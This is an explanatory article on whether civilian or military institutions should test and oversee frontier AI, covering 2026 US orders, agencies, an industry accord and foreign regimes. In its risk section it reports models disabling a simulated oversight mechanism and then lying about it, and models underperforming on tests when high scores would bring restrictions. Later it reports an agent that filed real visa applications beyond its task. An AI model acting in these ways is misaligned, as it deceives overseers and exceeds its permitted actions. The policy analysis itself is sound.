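# Civilian or military control of AI safety policy and oversight

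## What civilian and military control of AI safety mean

The debate over civilian or military control of AI safety is about which public institutions should make the rules for advanced AI, test the systems and supervise the companies that build them. This includes deciding who in government tests a newly trained model that may be dangerous, who judges the result and who has the authority to act on it. The candidates include defence departments and intelligence services, civilian agencies of scientists and regulators, and international bodies.

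Governments have begun to choose between civilian and military control of AI safety. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 gave the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency within the Department of Defense, the job of deciding whether a model's hacking abilities cross a secret threshold. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) objected to the choice of the NSA and to how little outsiders would learn of its conclusions.

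The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write text, produce software or operate a computer, whereas older AI systems each did one job. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, often run before release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from over 30 countries, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on pre-release tests do not reliably predict what a model will do in use. Some models can tell a test from real use, and in some experiments models scored lower than usual when researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions. The results therefore need interpretation, and different institutions may well interpret them differently.

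### Two ideas with one name

In its older sense, civilian control means that elected leaders command the armed forces. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* describes it as a chain of delegation in which the public gives governing authority to a government, and the government gives the use of force to a military. Civilians keep the rightful authority to decide, even on matters the officers know more about.

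A military strong enough to protect a society is also strong enough to threaten it, a problem the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the civil–military problematique. In *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) writes that a society needs a military that can defeat its enemies but is obedient enough, and of the right size, to pose no danger itself. He regards the civilians' "right to be wrong" as the main democratic norm here, and thinks it puts real strain on military professionalism. Whether the United States has the machinery for this kind of control is also disputed. In *Civilian Control and the Constitution*, Huntington (1956) argued that the Constitution, usually cited as proof that it does, had come to obstruct civilian control because its framers had provided for the eighteenth-century form of it.

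In its other sense, civilian control means that the work is done by a civilian agency, which is a public body outside the armed forces, the defence department and the intelligence services. A defence department under a civilian secretary meets the first definition but not this one. The same is true of the NSA, which answers to an elected president but is part of the defence establishment. Conversely, a country whose generals ignore its elected government could still have a science ministry that tests AI models. A civilian agency can also do military work, as the US Atomic Energy Commission did when it ran nuclear weapons development.

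People arguing about AI easily shift from one idea to the other. In early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with the AI company Anthropic, which wanted to bar the use of its models for fully autonomous lethal strikes and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon's position was that companies make the technology and the military decides how to use it. In Open Forum's *Gods and demons*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute found this defensible for now, for uses where the military answers to civilian democratic oversight. Such oversight is civilian control in the first sense. It concerns the use of AI and doesn't settle who should check the models for danger. Wroe also doubts that governments can remain just customers and occasional regulators as the technology spreads.

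Feaver's problem applies fairly directly to AI testing. An agency able to judge whether a model can break into computer networks will get early access to models that can. In August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA wanted this access. A civilian agency with the same access would be less of a worry, since it has no troops or surveillance operations that could use the models.

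### The six powers

"Control" of AI safety covers several different powers, and a proposal to give it to one institution or another is hard to assess until it is clear which of them the proposal includes. Six matter most:

1. Setting policy: deciding which dangers the government will address and what duties, if any, developers have.
2. Testing models: getting access to a model, designing the evaluations and running them.
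3. Fixing danger thresholds: deciding which results should trigger safeguards or restrictions.
4. Holding back a release: ordering a developer to delay, limit or abandon one.
5. Responding to incidents: investigating and containing harm, and repairing what allowed it.
6. Deciding what the public learns: publishing or withholding the methods, the results and the reasons.

Testing AI models and setting risk thresholds call for different kinds of authority. Testing is mostly technical, but setting a threshold also involves deciding how much risk to accept, and scientific expertise gives no one a special claim to the final say on that. Bengio and colleagues give an example from 2025. Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had reached the relevant capability threshold for weapons, although its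 tests had not definitely shown this. Someone with a greater tolerance for risk could have read the same results and released the model without the extra safeguards. Anthropic, a private company, tested the model, set the threshold and decided on the release. The civilians' right to be wrong applies most strongly to decisions like this, which elected leaders may claim because they are not purely technical.

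Different bodies can also hold different powers. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, the American order requires three bodies to design both the testing framework and the classified benchmark that sets the threshold: the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency within the Department of Homeland Security. The NSA Director then applies the threshold to each model. Testing is voluntary, and developers may offer up to 30 days' access before they give a model to other partners.

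The order rules out mandatory licensing, as National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* stresses, so no agency can formally stop a release. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) nonetheless calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Several bodies handle incidents. CISA issues binding instructions to federal agencies, the Treasury runs a clearinghouse for software flaws, and the Attorney General prosecutes. The White House finalised the testing framework in August 2026 but had not made it public when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September, or when Conner wrote in mid-October.

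### Five accounts of the danger

A risk model describes how AI could cause serious harm, through which steps and how likely. For frontier AI, the odds are unknown, and experts also disagree about whether some of the steps are possible at all and what present-day experiments show about future systems. Bengio and colleagues observe that products in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical reliability threshold, and that nobody can yet offer that kind of assurance for AI. Policymakers therefore face what they call an "evidence dilemma". Early rules may be useless or harmful and then stay in place, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

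This matters for the choice of institution because agencies tend to look for the dangers they know. The threshold in the American order covers only cyber capability, so a model could fall below it and still be dangerous in some other way. A government that picks its overseer first has to some extent also picked an account of the risk, possibly without meaning to. There are at least five such accounts, which are compatible but support different choices of institution.

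#### Misuse for cyber or biological attack

On this account, the danger is a hostile person or state with a capable AI assistant. The evidence from cybersecurity is strong. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities organisers had planted in real software. They also cite a developer's November 2025 report that an attacker had automated 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion. Experts disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more. The evidence in the review by Bengio and colleagues predates December 2025, and capabilities have advanced since then. Mondaq describes Anthropic's Mythos model, first released in April 2026 to roughly 50 organisations, as notably good at finding and exploiting severe software flaws.

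The evidence on biological risks is harder to interpret. In one study, a 2025 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. But some experts argue that equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures still stop most novices. Trials measuring how much AI helps people have given mixed results, and much of the relevant data is classified.

All this seems to call for security agencies, which know how attackers work and can keep secrets. I think the case for them is stronger in cybersecurity than in biology, because several of the biological remedies that Bengio and colleagues list, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and watching for outbreaks, are closer to the work of health authorities.

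#### Loss of control

In a loss of control, the AI system itself acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for severe loss of control: the system has capabilities that could undermine human control, it tends to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. Laboratory studies have produced partial examples of the first two. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it.

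Experts disagree more sharply about this account than about misuse. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The review's judgement that existing systems could not yet cause such a loss of control rests on evidence from 2025 and may be out of date.

If this account is right, the overseer needs researchers who can study a model during its development, and some authority over where people deploy it, such as in power grids or financial systems. A civilian agency with deep technical expertise seems to fit that description. It would also need access to the defence establishment's AI systems, since a military deployment can meet the third condition as easily as a commercial one.

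#### War and arms racing

A third group of writers worries about what states will do to each other in pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can match people across a wide range of tasks. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents differing views of the danger. Sarah Kreps fears a long, ambiguous period before AGI in which rivals misjudge each other, so she thinks a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage sees speed as the problem because competitors cut corners on safety. James Fearon doubts that AGI would free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. He worries more about individuals and small groups acquiring weapons of mass destruction, which is again a concern about misuse. Karl Mueller points out that a false belief about a rival's progress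 could be enough to provoke an attack.

Defence ministries are responsible for war, and on any view they would also handle deterrence and the protection of AI facilities. If Brundage is right, though, an agency whose main task is to stay ahead of a rival is poorly placed to slow down. An international arrangement fits his account better, but its form is also disputed. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think traditional arms control would fail because civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would have to examine economic and military secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards for distinguishing civilian from military AI.

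#### Concentration of power

The danger might instead come from whoever controls the most capable systems. Wroe describes how a company whose AI helps to build its successor could turn a small lead into an insurmountable one. A small group could also tamper with a model during its development so that the model secretly serves them. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether security measures would prevent such tampering, and nobody has established that the tampering would work in practice.

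Wroe concludes that the state should have a larger role because a democratic state, unlike a company, answers to its people. Anyone who fears the state's use of AI will want it to have a smaller one, or will at least want courts, legislatures and rival agencies that can check whoever controls the models. This account gives the least support to any single overseer, civilian or military, because the overseer may become the threat.

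#### Everyday harm to consumers and rights

The last account concerns fraud, fabricated sexual images, bad medical advice, discrimination and invasions of privacy. Some of these harms are among the best documented, but they are a small part of frontier AI policy. The American order creates no new privacy, consumer or anti-discrimination safeguards, according to Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*, and bases its dealings with developers on national security. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias and privacy, so their review doesn't show how experts weigh those harms against the others.

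Consumer regulators, civil rights bodies and courts are the obvious institutions here, partly because much of the harm appears only after release. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, extra training to sound warm or empathetic made language models 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores barely changed. An agency that has a model for 30 days before release and tests it for hacking ability would have little chance of noticing these errors.

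## Who tests and supervises advanced AI in 2026

Congress has passed no law that requires AI developers to submit their models for testing. The United States relies instead on presidential documents and voluntary agreements, most of them made between May and December 2026. In early May, a small centre in the Commerce Department was signing agreements that let the government test unreleased models. In June, the President assigned the NSA to decide which models have dangerous hacking abilities, and in October he chose the Director of National Intelligence to lead a task force on AI as a whole.

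### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Trump signed the order on 2 June after a delay, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Most of the official text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns cyber defence. Agencies are to harden their networks and hire more specialists, and CISA is to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. Section 3 contains the entire testing scheme.

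That section gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA until 1 August to build the scheme. They had to consult several others, including the President's science and technology adviser and the Commerce Secretary, who acts through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Commerce was a late addition to this list. The order does not mention Commerce's AI testing centre, which is part of NIST.

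Clause (a) requires the three bodies to build the classified benchmark and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". It then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA Director. This most naturally means that the Director applies the threshold to each model, which is also Mondaq's reading. But the only determination mentioned in the clause's previous sentence is that of the threshold itself, so the Director may also have the final say on where the threshold is set.

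Before deciding, the Director must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the Director of CISA and others from the Department of Defense, which the administration also calls the Department of War. This second list omits Commerce, so NIST has some say in how the government builds the test but is not guaranteed a say in what the NSA concludes from it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, divides the work in much the same way. It lists the NSA first among the agencies responsible for the benchmark and omits NIST. For the voluntary framework, it lists Treasury first and includes NIST. Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require them to tell Congress or the public.

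*Clause (b): voluntary access.* A developer that takes part would go through roughly these steps:

1. It asks the government whether a model under development meets the definition of a covered frontier model.
2. If the answer is yes, it can give the government the 30 days' access, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The May draft had allowed 90 days.
3. It works with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next.

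The public launch may come much later than the release to trusted partners. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) reported in May that Anthropic was not yet comfortable releasing Mythos to the public. The choice of partners could also matter commercially, since a bank or software company with early access can look for flaws in its own systems before attackers get a similar tool.

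Under clause (c), nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This is narrower than most summaries suggest, because it limits what officials can do under section 3 but does not stop Congress from creating a licence or the President from relying on some other power. By July the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, a step that the Congressional Research Service contrasts with the order's voluntary approach. So the government has shown that it can get a model withdrawn even without a licensing procedure.

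The same briefing lists three ways a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short. It also warns that a government store of model details and threat data would attract attackers. According to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026), the White House told leading developers in August that the programme would exclude open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download and alter. Because developers can't recall these models once copies are in circulation, a check before release would be more useful for them than for any others.

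### The June memorandum and the NSA's two roles

On 5 June the President signed a second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its main purpose is to get AI into military and intelligence work faster. It directs the defence and intelligence agencies to speed up procurement, buy from several suppliers and give their staff the most advanced models "without delay".

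The memorandum also gives these agencies testing work. The Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of War, acting through the NSA Director, had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and validating AI in national security. The NSA's AI Security Center was to partner with willing companies. These partnerships could include joint attempts to break a model's defences, help with vetting staff and better protection for data centres. A classified annex was due within 90 days.

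People who worry about loss of control would welcome some of the memorandum's requirements. AI systems that the agencies adopt must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and controllability is defined as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. But these standards cover only the systems that the agencies themselves use. Agencies must also make sure that no company can disable or materially change a system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though this requirement can be waived for up to a year.

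The memorandum replaced President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024. The 2024 memorandum had made Commerce's testing institute the government's main point of contact with developers for voluntary safety testing, and assigned classified testing of cyber threats to the NSA. The NSA's technical role therefore predates the 2026 order, but its authority to decide which models the scheme covers is newer.

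In August, the NSA sought access to all models. According to ExecutiveGov, the agency's talks with developers were meant to carry out the voluntary testing scheme and were also part of a push to acquire the best AI for the NSA's own use. Access could mean using a service the company runs, installing the model on government computers, or having it test the security of classified networks. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, did not say which companies were involved, whether any had handed over an unreleased model, or whether the pre-release scheme was fully running.

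The NSA also shares its leader, General Joshua Rudd, with US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* reports that a joint task force of the two organisations is working out how to run commercial models on their most secret systems. A Cyber Command officer leads the task force, and the NSA's AI Security Center supplies most of the expertise. The staff who know most about testing models under the order may well be the same people the military asks to deploy them.

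### What CAISI does

The Commerce Department's testing centre began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the President told agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Its 2025 mandate, which was broader than the NSA's benchmark, was to run unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks.

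CAISI cannot require companies to hand over models, so it works through agreements. In May it added Google, Microsoft and xAI to its earlier partners, Anthropic and OpenAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, Gold reported, and the new agreements covered research and testing before and after release. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, companies supply versions with weakened safeguards so that testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI, a civilian body, can therefore work with classified information, although the order assigned the classified benchmark to others.

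CAISI has few resources. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Gold that the centre lacked the staff and computing power of the big companies, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its evaluations. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference with the findings, while others hope that closeness to the President will bring the centre more influence and money.

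### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October the President announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. It would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. He is a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names three vice chairs:

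- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection and competition
- Emil Michael, Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering and the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency

Two of the leaders come from the security side and two from civilian agencies, under an intelligence chief. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael showed a push to treat model safety as a national security matter that the executive branch decides in secret. Ferguson's presence complicates that view slightly, because his agency could in principle address the consumer harms that Toh thinks the government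 is neglecting.

The Force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), that began a 120-day period, so the Force's report to the President is due around 12 February 2027. Hindustan Times lists the report's subjects as AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible drawbacks of too much regulation. Under the charter's reported terms, the Force can recommend rules but cannot make them. The first meeting did not discuss any new rules.

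The meeting did commission a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. According to Stan, the council will study the security of computer systems and essential infrastructure, biological risks and other uses of AI that could be either harmless or harmful, and "model control and accountability". The work on model control is the closest US oversight has come to a formal inquiry into loss of control. If the council examines that subject seriously, the government will have an assessment of dangers that the NSA's benchmark does not measure.

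#### Reporting incidents

The Force's most concrete work so far concerns what companies must tell the government when something goes wrong. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the case behind this work. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Between May and August, the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

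The Force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to repair any harm. It then assigned Michael, a Pentagon official, to design the process by which labs report breaches, hacks and similar events, although the visa case involved a private company's test and a civilian department's website. No law currently backs the demand for disclosure, but the Force is considering mandatory reporting. Clayton called the government "the cop on the beat" in an interview covered by MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a software vendor's news item, says the Force is urging agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents. That would give companies a reason to report, but Emergent's claim needs better confirmation.

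Civilian and security agencies do work together on AI oversight. On 16 October CAISI, CISA and the NSA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, meaning systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains the document's central new term, "control incident", as an event in which an AI system takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the operator's limits. The AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. If an attacker hijacks an agent by planting instructions in text it reads, the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, so the hijacking does not count as the primary cause of a control incident.

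This distinction is useful because it separates loss of control from misuse and gives engineers something they can count. Under the practices, companies should also expect that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings. The recommended measures include strict limits on network access, ways to stop an agent quickly, and risk assessments before training begins.

### The White House Accord

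The companies' own promises are in a separate document, which the President and six companies signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord.

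iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) lists the four layers of supervision that each company promised: internal controls that monitor what its AI can do, an internal team to run them, independent outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the team. Most of these supervisors would work for the company or under contract to it. The President called the accord "morally binding", and a working group under Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross is responsible for following it up.

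The accord initially had no publicly known timetable. On 3 December officials met the signatories and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for preventing models from entering digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and its board committee should aim to have met to review compliance.

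These dates make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its word, but not whether the controls work. An auditor could check that a monitoring system exists and still have no agreed standard for how much dangerous behaviour it should catch. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force. Until it does, a signatory that misses a deadline mainly risks embarrassment and the government's displeasure, which may matter a lot to companies that want federal contracts.

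### After the midterm elections

The congressional elections of 3 November changed who in Congress can question these arrangements. Democrats will hold at least 54 of 100 Senate seats and 252 of 435 House seats, according to Novak's opinionated *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*, written days after the vote, when two Senate and 25 House races were still uncalled. From January they will control the committees that can hold hearings, demand documents and propose budgets. The Force's report will arrive about six weeks after they take control.

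Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if all vote. Even if Democrats won every uncalled race, they would have only 56 and 277. The new majorities are therefore more likely to affect oversight through funding and investigations than through laws the President opposes, at least until his term ends in January 2029. Doubling CAISI's $10 million would cost little, and the Congressional Research Service has pointed out that Treasury made no specific request to fund its clearinghouse in 2027. Two Democratic representatives criticised the Force in October. Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would lead to concrete protections or was a public relations exercise.

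Meanwhile, the executive branch has kept creating new bodies to deal with AI. Two days after the election, the Justice Department announced its own task force, meant to keep foreign actors and fraudsters from compromising or misusing American AI.

### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry. Like CAISI, it tests models by agreement and has no legal power to demand access to them. In February 2025 ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and gave it a team on criminal misuse, shared with the Home Office. They also announced closer work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. So Britain uses much the same kind of expertise as the United States, but the civilian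 institute runs the tests and publishes many of its findings. According to an Associated Press comparison, it has about $80 million a year for this work.

The European Union has the strongest formal powers of the four. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. From August 2026, the Commission can run its own evaluations, require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the company if it refuses.

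Article 2 of the Act, however, excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. Because of the word "exclusively", a model that a company sells to both consumers and an army remains under the Act in its civilian use, while the army's own system is the member state's responsibility. Europe's civilian supervisor therefore has real authority but cannot see military deployments.

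China also separates civilian and military oversight, though under a different political system. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies, including the ministries for science, industry and public security, issued the 2023 rules for generative AI. Services offered to the public that can influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. Much of this regulation concerns forbidden content. The rules don't apply to organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they exclude military systems and much private research.

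The People's Liberation Army answers to the Central Military Commission, and the Data Security Law of 2021 leaves rules on military data to that commission. But Xi Jinping chairs both the Military Commission and the Communist Party commission that directs the internet regulator, and a policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages the army to use civilian technology. China's civilian and military bodies divide the administrative work, but neither side has much independence from the Party leadership.

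### The six powers in each place

| Power | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting policy | President and White House; the Super Intelligence Force advises | Science and technology ministry; Parliament for new laws | Parliament and Council make the law; the Commission applies it | Party leadership; Cyberspace Administration and other ministries |
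| Testing models | NSA for classified cyber tests; CAISI by agreement; companies and their auditors | AI Security Institute, by agreement; companies | Companies, by legal duty; the Commission can run its own tests | Companies and regulators, for covered public services |
| Fixing danger thresholds | NSA Director for cyber, using a process built with Treasury and CISA | No legal threshold; companies set their own | Computing threshold in law; the Commission can also designate models | Cyberspace Administration and standards bodies, largely about content |
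| Holding back a release | No standing power under the order; the administration has required one suspension | No dedicated power | Commission can require restriction, withdrawal or recall | Regulators can refuse registration or suspend a service |
| Responding to incidents | Pentagon official designs reporting; CISA, Treasury and Justice Department act | National Cyber Security Centre for cyber; police and sector regulators | AI Office receives reports; national authorities also act | Cyberspace Administration and police; the military for its own systems |
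| Deciding what the public learns | White House and NSA for the order's tests; Commerce for CAISI's | AI Security Institute, within its agreements with companies | Commission, subject to confidentiality rules; companies publish some information | Cyberspace Administration, which lists registered services |

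## The case for defence and security agencies

People who want defence and security agencies to run AI safety usually believe that advanced AI may soon be a weapon that decides wars. In their view, a product regulator could supervise AI if it were mainly a commercial product, but leaving such a weapon to private companies and a small civilian testing centre looks reckless.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a forceful case for treating AI as a weapon in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 online series *Situational Awareness*. He called it "an insane proposition" that the government would let a start-up develop superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. He forecast some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In his scenario, the defence department might work with the AI labs roughly as it does with Boeing, and the labs would merge more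 or less voluntarily. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power.

Five months later a similar idea reached Congress. The *2024 Report to Congress* came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to study the security effects of trade with China. Its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, a reference to the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The Commission called for two steps, neither of which concerned testing or oversight. It wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and it wanted the Secretary of Defense to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the top priority level for government orders.

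All 12 commissioners approved the report. But Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* said that the recommendation read like an insertion and that AGI seemed to appear nowhere else in the report's 800 pages. The recommendation's place at the top of the list is therefore weak evidence that the Commission had studied the question in depth.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, also treated superintelligence as a national security problem. However, they warned that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence could provoke rivals to sabotage it with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They preferred deterrence, keeping advanced chips and dangerous capabilities away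 from hostile groups, and building up American industry.

Both 2024 texts predate the current administration, which has adopted some of their language. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, as Gibbons (2026) recounts in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. In a September 2026 Townhall essay, Rob Maness, a retired Air Force colonel who once wrote nuclear war plans, argued for applying the methods of nuclear policy to AI, including a strict chain of command, deterrence and arms control. But he rejects a government monopoly on advanced models, which he considers impossible and incompatible with a free economy.

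These writers disagree about how much the state should own or run. There are five arguments for giving security agencies a leading role, and some support giving the agencies more power than others do.

### Security agencies know what attackers can do

1. How dangerous a capability is depends on what attackers can already do, what they are trying to attack and which defences would stop them.
2. Much of this information is secret, and security agencies hold it.
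3. Testers without it will misjudge some models.
4. So security agencies should judge which capabilities are dangerous.

Security agencies can use secret information to judge how serious a test result is. If a model finds a flaw in the software of a common router, an outside tester may consider it one flaw among hundreds, but an agency that has watched a foreign intelligence service break into those routers will treat it as an emergency. Secret information can also show that an alarming test result gives attackers nothing new.

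Congressional investigators have also relied on secret material. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) warned, in a report with a classified annex, that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

The argument is much stronger for cyberattacks than for loss of control, since knowing what foreign hackers are doing is little help in predicting whether a model will disobey its own operators. It also supports a smaller role for security agencies than its conclusion suggests, because the government can share secrets with civilian testers who have security clearances, and CAISI's agreements already allow it to work in classified settings. Security agencies therefore have a good claim to help with testing and to advise on cyber thresholds, but their access to secrets doesn't qualify them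 to decide how much risk the public should accept or what duties developers should have.

### Security agencies can protect models from theft

1. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are in effect the model itself. A thief who copies them can run the model and remove its safeguards.
2. Foreign intelligence services will try to steal them, and a company can't hold off a determined one alone.
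3. Security agencies can supply the protection that companies lack.
4. So the most capable models should be under those agencies' protection.

Aschenbrenner thought this was almost enough by itself to require a government project. He wanted extreme vetting of researchers, constant monitoring, work in secure rooms, limits on leaving the job and physical protection for data centres. Research by the RAND Corporation supports the second premise. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), RAND found that without government help, companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing weights.

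His forecast about theft is harder to assess. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his prediction that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. The House committees have since concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, which seems to confirm his forecast.

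Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports allegations that Chinese developers used distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, and collected those answers through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. This method doesn't require the weights, so armed guards and vetted staff would not have stopped them, though better checks on customers might have. Guarding weights also does nothing about open-weight models, and the committees found that American businesses already use Chinese ones widely.

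Security agencies still have a role in protecting model weights, but this isn't one of the six powers. An agency can guard a laboratory without deciding what the laboratory may release. The June memorandum takes roughly this approach when it lets the NSA help willing companies vet staff and protect data centres. Aschenbrenner objects that a company's safety precautions won't matter once a rival has its model. If he is right, every safety policy depends on good security, but that doesn't mean the people who provide security should write the policy.

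### Security agencies have the money and staff

1. Testing frontier models and responding to incidents take money, computing power, cleared staff and people on duty at all hours.
2. Security agencies have these now, and civilian testers mostly don't.
3. Dangerous models may arrive before the government can build up a civilian agency.
4. So security agencies should do the work.

Defence and security agencies have more resources than their civilian counterparts. CAISI is short of money and staff, while the NSA has long run secret networks and round-the-clock operations. Military organisations can also maintain demanding technical standards for decades, as the US Navy has with its nuclear reactors.

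Still, CAISI is small because elected officials have kept it small. Congress could raise its funding to match that of Britain's civilian institute in one budget, but finding staff and getting them security clearances would take longer.

Security agencies also don't have all the relevant expertise. To judge catastrophic AI risks, Hastings-Woodhouse suggested people from CAISI and from independent research groups such as METR and Redwood Research, as well as experts in testing defence technology. Much of the knowledge about loss of control is therefore outside the defence establishment, whatever the agencies' budgets.

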